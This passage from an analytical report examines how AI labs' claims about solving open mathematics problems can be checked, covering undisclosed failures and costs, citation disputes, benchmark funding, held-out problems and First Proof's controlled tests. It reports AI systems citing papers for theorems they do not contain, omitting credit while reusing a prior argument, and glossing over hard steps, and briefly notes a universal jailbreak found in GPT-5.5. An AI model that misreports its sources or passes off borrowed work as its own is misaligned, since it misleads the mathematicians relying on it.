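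He argues that most of the public evidence did not come from controlled conditions. People announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the compute, the human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. In April he had told Quanta Magazine, for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

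Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, group Tao's complaints into four shortcomings and add a fifth, that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems. The August results show why such comparisons matter. A day after OpenAI announced them, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved five of the ten problems with Claude Fable, which was already public. He said it had worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access. This suggests that Astra's lead over public models was smaller than the announcement implied, though not that Fable can solve half of all open problems, because OpenAI had chosen ten that a model could solve. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argued that OpenAI should have given its own public model, Sol, the same problems and a similar budget as a control.

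The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about its three largest announcements.

| | Ten results, August | Navier–Stokes, September | Mass release, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | More than ten; number not given | All open Millennium Prize problems and a few others | About 4,000 |
| Compute | About $2,000 of tokens for the ten solutions | About 130 billion output tokens | Average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
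| Human guidance | People helped write the papers; prompts not published | Staff passed ideas between groups of agents | One prompt to one agent for nearly every paper |

### Success rates

OpenAI gave no success rate for the August results, but its researcher Noam Brown said that the team had tried other major problems, including Millennium Prize problems, without success, and that it hadn't spent much on each one.

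Three weeks later, in the post *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari passed on "word on the math streets of SF" that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions (Persiflage, 2026). He said he didn't know how much of an insider his source was. The figure was in the range he had expected, but he acknowledged that this might be confirmation bias. By early September, theHigherGeometer (2026) was repeating the rumour on Mastodon as a success rate of about 2%.

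The figure of 500 attempted problems is hearsay, and OpenAI may have solved more than the ten it published. It called its August results "a selection", and a commenter on Calegari's post had heard that the company had plenty of unreleased results. If OpenAI had solved 40 of the 500 and published the ten most interesting, its success rate would have been 8%. The rumour makes it reasonable to guess that most attempts failed, but doesn't support much more than that.

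In October OpenAI stated in its repository that it had given the model about 4,000 problems during the evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*. The release has 372 entries, about 9.3% of that number.

The 9.3% figure divides 372 families of results by 4,000 problems, and a family can contain several papers. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science containing 73 papers in total. If some families answer more than one problem, 9.3% understates the share of problems answered. But it also counts partial progress as success. By OpenAI's count, the rate is about 8.4% for solving at least a special case and 5.9% for a full solution.

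The 4,000 is also a count of problems, not runs. If OpenAI ran the model ten times on each problem and published the best answer, it could still truthfully say that each paper came from one prompt to one agent. A customer who ran the model once on a problem would then have a lower chance of success than OpenAI had with ten runs.

Leech and colleagues point out that 9.3% is well below the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They don't say what the 45% was a percentage of, so the drop is hard to interpret. A success rate depends heavily on who chose the problems and why, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse or that either figure was wrong. In an invented example, OpenAI first gives the model 200 problems that its mathematicians think are promising, and it solves 90 of them, or 45%. It then solves 282 of another 3,800 less carefully chosen problems, or about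 7%, which brings the total to 372 of 4,000, or 9.3%.

The same caution applies to comparisons with February, when OpenAI attempted all ten First Proof problems and got about five right. Mathematicians had already solved those problems, so each was known to have a proof, but some of the 4,000 open problems may be ones that nobody can solve.

### What the solutions cost

In August OpenAI put the cost of all the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" at about $2,000, based on the prices it charged for Sol. That was the total for all ten problems, so the average was about $200 each. Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, and thezvi both read the figure this way, but Willison understood it as up to $2,000 for each problem.

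The $2,000 covers finding the ten solutions, but not writing the manuscripts or formalising the proofs. It apparently also excludes the problems the model failed to solve. If OpenAI tried 500 problems and spent $200 on each, the total would be about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. It could be higher still, because a successful run can stop when it finds a proof, while an unsuccessful one may continue until its budget runs out. The $2,000 is also a customer price for a different model, so Astra could have cost OpenAI more or less to run.

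OpenAI said that the average October result used as much compute as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. If the failed problems used as much compute on average as the successful ones, the whole evaluation would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. That is still cheap for a research paper, but it is about eleven times the average cost when only successes are counted.

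A few very long runs can also raise an average well above the typical time. If one of the 372 results had taken 1,000 hours, the other 371 would have averaged less than 20 minutes. OpenAI's post doesn't say whether its average includes the hardest results, and a median would have given a better idea of what a typical problem requires. The work on Navier–Stokes used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result, so the three-hour average is a poor guide to what a problem of that difficulty requires.

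### Prompts and reasoning summaries

A single prompt can contain almost any amount of human help. It might consist of the conjecture and the words "prove or disprove this", or it might include a page of advice from an expert who already suspects which method will work. Readers can't tell how much help a prompt gave unless they see it.

OpenAI published no prompts in August. In October, according to Leech and colleagues, it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten proofs, less than 3% of the 372 entries. Ten prompts drawn at random would be good evidence about the rest, because if OpenAI had often included expert advice in its prompts, some of that advice would probably appear in the sample. The ten are much weaker evidence if OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

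Constantin notes that two October results did not follow the standard procedure at all. One concerns the zeros of the zeta function, and a person also edited its write-up to make it more readable. The other proves the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. Both involve famous problems, so "one prompt to one agent" does not describe some of the work that readers were most likely to hear about.

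The reasoning summaries may help a mathematician understand a proof, but they are poor evidence of how the model found it, because they could omit dead ends, failed runs or hints from staff. In August OpenAI released a narration for each of the ten results. Willison explains that a model wrote these afterwards, reconstructing how each proof came together from reasoning that OpenAI kept private. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who had spent years on one of the ten problems, found its narration interesting but opaque. It stated the problem and then jumped to the key idea, and he still didn't know why anyone would have tried that approach. Leech and colleagues object to calling the October summaries "reasoning traces", since they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts.

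In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that as long as the training data and transcripts stay hidden, claims that language models reason their way to new science fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test that a scientific claim must be refutable in principle. This seems right about the original run, because outsiders have no observation that could refute a company's claim that its model had the key idea unaided. But they can test related claims, for example by giving the same model new problems once it is public.

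Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis left similar questions open. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, describes Alpöge's note as a record of interaction between man and machine. Calegari thinks Alpöge may have been better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. He guesses that this is partly skill and partly access to better models and more compute, but doesn't know how much is due to each. A mathematician hoping to get similar results with a subscription needs to know this more than anything else, and can't learn it from a proof in Lean.

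### The dispute over earlier work

The last item on Tao's list, overlap with the literature, caused the angriest dispute. OpenAI's August announcement originally said its ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians soon objected that two of the most exciting results relied on fairly recent ideas.

One result improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of very high dimension. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised in it an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) says that OpenAI presented the step as its own first innovation and did not cite the 2016 paper. A Google search for the three obvious terms returned that paper as the first hit. He suggested that either OpenAI had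 been careless about citations or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the source of an idea. He told Scientific American that the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

The other result is the construction of a non-sofic group. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He objected mainly to the publicity. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper, but that the announcement made it sound as if the field had been stuck.

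Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's paper cites Miller's work. Miller wrote on 3 August that it did not. *ThanksNOTgiving*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, says the paper cites all three earlier works, including Miller's once, for a preliminary step. Both could be right if they read different versions, because an OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company would make "small updates" to the paper that week. Even if the paper does cite Miller for a preliminary step, that doesn't address his charge about the main argument.

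OpenAI also revised its announcement to say that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem", according to the text reproduced by Human Progress. It removed the claim that the problems had seen no progress for a decade. The spokesperson said that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Miller himself had still received no response by 16 August.

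The theorems are true either way, but what they show about the model depends on where the argument about packing balls came from. If the model invented it, the model produced a new idea. If the model learned it from Miller's paper, the model applied an existing idea to solve a problem that the idea's inventors had left open. That is also impressive, and mathematicians do it often. Miller said he was deeply impressed by the result. But a model that combines existing ideas well may struggle with problems that require ideas nobody has published yet.

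Adamczewski and Bloom describe overlap as a spectrum, from repeating a whole solution the model has seen to combining known techniques in ways that would count as research if a person did it. The August results were clearly not repeats of solutions the model had seen, because the problems were open. Placing them more exactly on the spectrum requires experts in each field, who need good citations to do it quickly.

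Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for work they haven't published. Overlap with unpublished work is harder to check than overlap with a published paper, because readers can't search for it and have to rely on the people involved, including the company.

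### What the advisory group asked for

On 21 September OpenAI said that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It linked this to a new body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had first approached some of the members about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead, and OpenAI agreed. The nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, are unpaid and have no power over the companies they advise.

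Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that the members signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. He admits that companies can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. He joined anyway because he thinks mathematicians who refuse to say how a company should publish its results can hardly complain about how it does so. One commenter replied that if OpenAI had cared about academic standards, it could easily have hired mathematicians to help it meet them.

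AGMAI asked mathematicians for comments through a form on its website and received over 600 replies. On 29 September it published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which says that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them, though a plurality need not be a majority.

The replies help identify what mathematicians worry about, but they can't show what share of mathematicians holds each view, because people with strong opinions are more likely to fill in a form. If 30% of mathematicians wanted strict rules, and they were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 56% of the replies. A larger sample would not correct this. The group also promised not to publish individual replies without permission, so outsiders can't check its summary. Still, its recommendations don't depend much on the vote, since most are requests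 for information that readers need to judge the results.

AGMAI separates papers that some mathematician fully understands from those that no one does. It recommends the usual process of preprints, peer review and talks for the first kind. For the second, it lists what a company should supply, including the prompts and costs for every result. A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. This would be more informative than a single total, because a model that solved 300 of 1,000 minor problems and none of 3,000 famous ones would have an overall success rate of 7.5%, which doesn't describe its performance on either group.

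### What OpenAI did with the advice

OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's recommendations for its release a week later. The table compares the group's main requests with what OpenAI did.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Thorough citations and readable papers | Promised further improvement in future releases |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
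| A record of later changes | Kept earlier versions public and logged corrections |
| The model's name | Called it an "internal frontier model" |
| Prompts and a reasoning summary for each result | Supplied both for ten results |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | Published compute estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Lean proofs where possible, with their status | Supplied many and warned that other results "could have issues" |
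| Failures of comparable difficulty | Gave the number of problems attempted |
| Support for human understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| No tests of advanced problems on proprietary models | Said that continued testing was important |

OpenAI followed the advice most closely in keeping records. When it withdrew three manuscripts the next day, Retraction Watch could link to a public log that explained the sign error. The count of attempted problems was also a real improvement on August. OpenAI's failure to publish its prompts is harder to excuse. If it gave nearly every problem to one agent with one prompt, it had only a few hundred prompts to publish, and the papers already ran to 722 files. OpenAI may have left the prompts out to protect its methods, although its announcement did not give that reason.

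OpenAI said it would fund the events and share more soon, but it didn't say who would decide how to spend the money. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide, so that AI companies don't direct the study of their own results. Constantin reports that the advisers called the release a beginning and not a completion.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether companies should test advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models at all. AGMAI's first recommendation is that they stop, to avoid "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". A doctoral student may spend three years on a problem that a company's private model can solve in an afternoon, with no way to find out beforehand.

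*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains why OpenAI spoke before release. The model's progress had surprised the company's own mathematicians, and they had discussed how to tell the community so that the field could prepare. This is a good reason to announce results early, but OpenAI's first announcement did little to help the field prepare. For the 15 days until the release, mathematicians knew that the model had solved more than 100 problems but often did not know which ones. The student could reasonably have worried about her thesis without being able to tell whether she needed to change it.

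OpenAI says it did not release the model at once because mathematical discoveries can have many applications, and it needs to work out how to deploy the model responsibly. Its October post gives no release date and describes no particular danger. The delay was still short, however, as OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, less than six weeks before the post. Companies also normally test a model before they sell it.

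OpenAI also argues that it has to keep testing internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. This justifies testing, but not necessarily on open problems. The company could learn a lot about a model from problems with unpublished solutions, like those in First Proof, without taking problems away from anyone. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that such problems are few and may be too easy for current systems, while success on open problems directly measures whether AI can advance a field.

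AGMAI's request would therefore make AI progress harder for outsiders to follow. Without tests on open problems, they would not have had the October proofs to check or the figure of 4,000 attempts to question. AGMAI seems to partly accept this, since it also asks companies that do produce significant results to release them as soon as possible.

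## Outsiders given access to unreleased models

Even when a company publishes its model's failures, readers have to trust its count. An outsider with access to the model can count them independently. Companies have given outsiders access to unreleased models in several ways, some of which require much more trust in the company than others.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can establish | What still depends on the company's word |
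|---|---|---|
| The company runs an outsider's test and reports the score | That people outside the company wrote the questions | The score, the settings and the number of runs |
| The company runs the test and an outsider marks it | How many of the submitted answers were right | How the model produced them, and whether there were other runs |
| An evaluator queries the model before launch | A success rate on the evaluator's own problems | Which model was answering |
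| Selected mathematicians use the model | How it did on their problems and how much help it needed | Which model they had, and why the company chose them |
| A government institute tests the model under an agreement | Whether it has particular abilities or weaknesses | Whether the version on sale is the one tested |

OpenAI produced o3's FrontierMath score in December 2024 without Epoch AI taking part in the runs. For ChatGPT Agent, released later, OpenAI ran the benchmark 16 times and Epoch AI graded the answers. Outside grading removed any doubt about the marking, but a grader can't tell whether a company made 30 runs and submitted only the best 16.

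### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had supported it. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems and had agreed to keep them confidential. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the support became public on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's record score, through one sentence of thanks in an updated version of the benchmark's paper. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, criticized Epoch AI for not telling the contributors. According to the post, most of them probably thought that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

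According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received this permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions.

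The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted in a reply to the LessWrong post that the organization had told some contributors but not others, and called this a mistake.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train a model on the solutions. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders would struggle to check whether it was kept and people often train on data without noticing.

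Other commenters pointed out that a company can gain an advantage without training on the problems. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a model on 180 problems and announces the best score. If every version has a 25% chance of solving each problem, the best of the 20 will score about 31% on average, by luck alone.

Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold some solutions from OpenAI. Besiroglu's first statement suggested that this held-out set already existed, but Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer wrote at about the same time that it was still being developed. The set therefore came too late to check the December announcement. Glazer believed o3's score was legitimate but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it yet.

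Held-out problems are more useful for later models. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI can see the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but not their solutions. In Tier 4, 20 of the 48 problems are held out, and OpenAI can't see those problems or their solutions. The Tier 4 arrangement is safer because a company that can see a problem can pay a mathematician to solve it.

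The table compares scores on the two kinds of problem. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Tiers | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% | 50% |

If OpenAI's access had inflated these scores, its models should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. In Tier 4 they did much worse on those problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better, but with only 53 held-out solutions, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. This comparison could therefore easily miss a modest advantage.

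The Tier 4 results are also weaker evidence because the 20 held-out problems may be easier for AI, which could hide an unfair advantage on the other 28. Models from other companies would make a good control because they have seen neither group. If their scores show the same gap between the two groups, the held-out problems are probably easier and OpenAI's models probably gained little from its access.

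The question matters less once a model solves nearly every problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, which has had 41 private problems since Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. If OpenAI still has solutions to no more than 28 of them, a model that had only memorised those solutions would score at most 68%. If the reported score covers the whole private set, memorisation alone can't explain it.

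OpenAI's rivals have a separate complaint because they can't use the problems to develop their own models. Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems. On the collection's *FrontierMath* page, it offers, for a fee, the programs that check solutions and promises not to give any company exclusive access.

### Testing a model before launch

Epoch AI had access to GPT-5.4 before its release in 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4, and the model solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. This is much better evidence of ability than OpenAI's announcement about o3, because an outside organisation tested the model on a fixed set of problems and counted its failures as well as its successes.

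A test before launch is especially valuable if the company later releases the model, because otherwise outsiders can't repeat the test. ARC Prize retested o3 after its release and found that it scored far lower than the preview version had.

Evaluators usually send their questions to a company-run service and can't see which weights produce the answers. The company may also have good reasons to change the model between the test and the launch. This happened after the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, though that test covered security rather than mathematics. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration.

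The institute's work was useful because it found a serious weakness that OpenAI could then address, but it could not show the public whether the model on sale was safe. Similarly, a mathematics score can't show how well the model on sale performs if the company changes the model or its compute after the test.

### What mathematicians reported about Google's models

In August 2025, Google gave the gold-level version of Deep Think to a small group of mathematicians. Logan Kilpatrick said the purpose was "to test the value of the full capabilities", according to VentureBeat, and Google said it would use the mathematicians' feedback to improve the product. Google's announcement didn't specify a common set of problems for them to try or a date for a public report, so this was closer to product research than to an evaluation.

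Two detailed accounts from early 2026 describe mathematicians and scientists working with related Google systems. Neither identifies its model as the one that won gold, so both are only indirect evidence about that model.

The more revealing paper is *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps*, by Bryan, Elek and colleagues (2026). They used Deep Think and FullProof, an unpublished mathematics system built on Gemini, both without internet access. They wanted to count certain maps from a line into a flag variety, a space whose points represent nested chains, such as a line inside a plane inside a three-dimensional space. Three of the five authors already had a conjectured formula and strong numerical evidence for it.

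The mathematicians gave the systems a series of problems that started with small cases and built up to the full conjecture. The systems proved some of the small cases correctly, but none could prove the general case. The mathematicians then studied the AI's proofs and noticed that the number of choices at one step stayed the same even when the structure from the previous step varied. They saw how to generalise this and wrote new prompts that hinted at the strategy. With the hints, the systems proved the conjecture and then a stronger version of it.

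The paper explains that the AI couldn't prove the theorem until people had found a general strategy in its partial work. A press release could have left this out and still truthfully said that AI proved the theorem. The paper also includes sample prompts, including one with the hints, and an answer from FullProof edited only for formatting. Readers can therefore judge how much help the systems received, but the paper gives no success rate and says only that the authors tried "a significant number of different prompts".

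The testers had a stake in the system. Two coauthors, Freddie Manners and George Salafatinos, thank Google DeepMind for employment and hospitality, and Salafatinos developed FullProof. But the testers had little reason to invent failures, so their account of what the system couldn't do is especially credible.

The other account, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), collects case studies in which researchers mostly used a "Google-internal advanced version" of Deep Think. It describes the Olympiad models only as "similar". Google had added a long series of verification steps to this version, and human experts also checked its work. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Deep Think had scored up to 90% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, the set of 30 problems on which the gold-level model had scored 65.7%. Mathematicians who praised Deep Think in 2026 may therefore have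 used a much stronger system than the one that won gold.

Selection can also bias the published results. A company naturally invites mathematicians who are interested in AI, and those who prove a theorem with the model's help are more likely to write a paper than those who spend a month on it without success. The company could avoid this by asking each tester to name a few problems beforehand and publishing every outcome.

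Outside testing works only if the testers are free to speak. Confidentiality clauses can matter a great deal even when everyone involved means well. Under such a clause, Epoch AI couldn't name the funder of its FrontierMath benchmark until the funder was about to announce a record score, which was when readers most needed to know about the connection.

### Who pays for the test

Google commissioned Epoch AI's evaluation of the public version of Deep Think, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. The report includes findings unfavorable to Google. For example, one of the two mathematicians who tried Deep Think on their own research found that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro was substantially better at citing the literature.

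Deep Think also failed a primary-school problem that asks how many trucks are needed to carry 80 flagstones in one trip, if each stone weighs 75 pounds and each truck can carry 2,000 pounds. The answer is four, because a truck can hold only 26 whole stones, so three trucks can carry only 78. Dividing the total weight of 6,000 pounds by 2,000 gives three, but this ignores that the stones must stay whole.

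xAI, the company that makes Grok, likewise paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 and supplied compute credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement, kept the right to publish whatever it found, and reported a score of just 2% on Tier 4. In both cases, payment evidently didn't buy a flattering report.

Payment can still influence which models outsiders test. Google paid for a test of its product, so even an honest report could not establish how good the gold-level system was. A company that suspects its internal model is disappointing can choose not to order an evaluation. To prevent this, a company could sign a contract before anyone knows the score, naming the exact model and the evaluator's publication date.

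### Fingerprints published in advance

Such a contract would need a way to identify the exact model, such as a cryptographic commitment. A program called a hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long with the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint. A company can publish the fingerprint now and the file later, and anyone can then check that the file hasn't changed.

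In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, which established that he had the law without revealing it. He published the solution two years later.

At the Olympiad, a company could have committed to its model's answers by publishing a cryptographic hash of the proofs before the official solutions came out, then releasing the proofs after the closing ceremony. This would have proved that the company had those exact proofs when it published the hash. It wouldn't have shown that a model wrote them or how many others the company had thrown away.

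If the answer is short, such as a small whole number, anyone can find it by computing the fingerprints of 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matches. The company should therefore add a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint. It must also commit to a single answer, because otherwise it could publish one fingerprint for "true" and another for "false", and later reveal only the file that turned out to be right.

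If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of o3's weights in December 2024, it could later have given the weights to an auditor, who could have confirmed that they belonged to the announced model and tested it. A fingerprint alone doesn't help an evaluator who can only send questions to the company's servers, because it doesn't show which weights are producing the answers. The evaluator would need to run the weights independently or use special hardware that certifies which program it is running. The company would also have to commit to the harness and the compute settings.

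Parts of this are already common practice. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, displays SHA-256 fingerprints for large weight files so users can check that a download is intact. The First Proof mathematicians made something close to a commitment in February 2026 by posting their solutions in encrypted form before revealing them. But neither Google's announcement that it was sharing the gold-level model nor OpenAI's announcement of its October results included a fingerprint of the model's weights.

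Companies could also use commitments to make their success rates more believable. Before a run, a company would publish a fingerprint of its full list of problems to try. Rivals would learn nothing from the fingerprint, and the company could not quietly remove the failures when it published the list afterwards. It could still cheat by trying the problems in secret first and listing only the ones its model had solved, unless an outsider chose the problems.

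## Controlled tests limited to publicly available models

In 2026 two outside groups chose the problems, ran the AI systems themselves and published both failures and successes. First Proof used research problems that its contributors had solved but not published, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős used unsolved problems. Both groups fixed the problems and rules before running any system, so readers can calculate a success rate without relying on an AI company's count.

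### How First Proof ran its second batch

In First Proof's first batch, in February, participants ran their own models, and nobody could verify how much people had helped. For the second batch, the organisers ran everything themselves. Contributors supplied problems from their own research, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They recorded in advance how new and difficult they thought the proof was, and agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contributors also tried their problems on several public models, for up to 30 minutes each. None of those models solved any of the ten problems the organisers chose.

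Four AI systems each received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return proofs, with no human help and no limit on compute. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got the same short prompt for every problem. The other three were harnesses that academic teams built around public models. The organisers ran the code on machines they controlled and later published the proofs, code, logs and costs.

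Thirty mathematicians then refereed the proofs, with two or three experts on each. They saw animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' real names. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection, and the first two ratings counted as a pass. An error counted as minor only if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof passed no matter how bad its writing or citations were.

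| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept failing, so the referees had 39 proofs instead of 40. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem on its own, so ProofCouncil probably would have too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives the best score as "six or seven". Technical faults also corrupted part of the Momus run.

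Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade across four systems, but no single system passed more than six. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as the single prompt and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two that the single prompt did not.

One of those two concerned whether a heat equation with random disturbances can have more than one long-run statistical state. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil proved it by a different route, with a stronger intermediate result, for $313. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

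The other success depended on the referees' judgement. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality holds, and nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved it for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions, but missed the link to an older conjecture that the contributors considered their main idea. The referees passed this answer with minor revisions, but a stricter panel might have called it a partial solution.

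### What the AI systems got wrong

The referees repeatedly found that the systems proved routine steps in meticulous detail and then rushed through the hardest one, often by calling it standard. The systems also sometimes cited papers that did not contain the result they needed. On problem 4, by the MIT mathematician Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's papers for a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. None of the four systems made substantial progress on that problem.

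Richard Schwartz based Problem 2 on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had published in 2025. Three systems solved it by adapting his argument, but two of them didn't cite his paper, even though they reused the labels in his proof. The referees accepted all three solutions as correct, but noted that a journal would probably have immediately rejected a person's submission that omitted the citation. A mathematician using these systems would have to check the references as carefully as the proofs.

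### Why First Proof excluded private models

First Proof's organisers ran the tests themselves to be completely certain about the prompts and any human involvement. They also wanted to tell mathematicians about tools they could use. A system was therefore eligible only if its models were publicly available by 28 May 2026 and First Proof could publish the system's code, output and logs. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models.

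Testing only publicly available models sacrifices information about the strongest models but makes the remaining results much more useful. In February, OpenAI's internal model got about five of ten problems right after staff suggested strategies and chose between attempts. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also got five right, on different problems and without help. A customer can use only the second result to judge what to expect from one prompt.

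First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic but used none of the money to pay its editors or directors. Blind refereeing and published logs would have made it hard to favour a donor. In the essay from his congress lecture, Tao singled out the second batch as an independent assessment under controlled conditions. He was also one of six principal investigators behind the UCLA system, which did no better than a single prompt.

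### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems between 2 and 5 October. This time the proofs could run to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Wrong answers earned negative marks, so a system could do better by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tried another harness on the same problems, lists the five totals. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) identifies the base models.

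| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege submitted only five proofs, so its score of three out of ten understates how reliable its answers were. MerLean did worse than Astra alone, even though Astra was one of its models. That may have been bad luck, but a harness can also fail to use a good model's work.

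First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in June. ProofCouncil's figure apparently counts the problem it lost to OpenAI's service as a success. The scores alone are weak evidence of improvement. If the old and new OpenAI models both had a 60% chance of solving each problem, the new one would still beat the old one by two or more problems about a quarter of the time. The new problems may also have been easier or harder. Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total, less than a third as much as its predecessor's, and ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888.

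Citations improved too, but only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate ones. ProofCouncil raised this to seven.

Kimi K3 was the weakest system tested in October. Every proof it submitted contained major errors, and reviewers found it generally less capable than OpenAI's best model from December 2025. Its run cost about $2,000 in total. It was also the easiest system to reproduce because it is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and repeat a test on exactly the same weights indefinitely, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

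### FrontierMath Erdős

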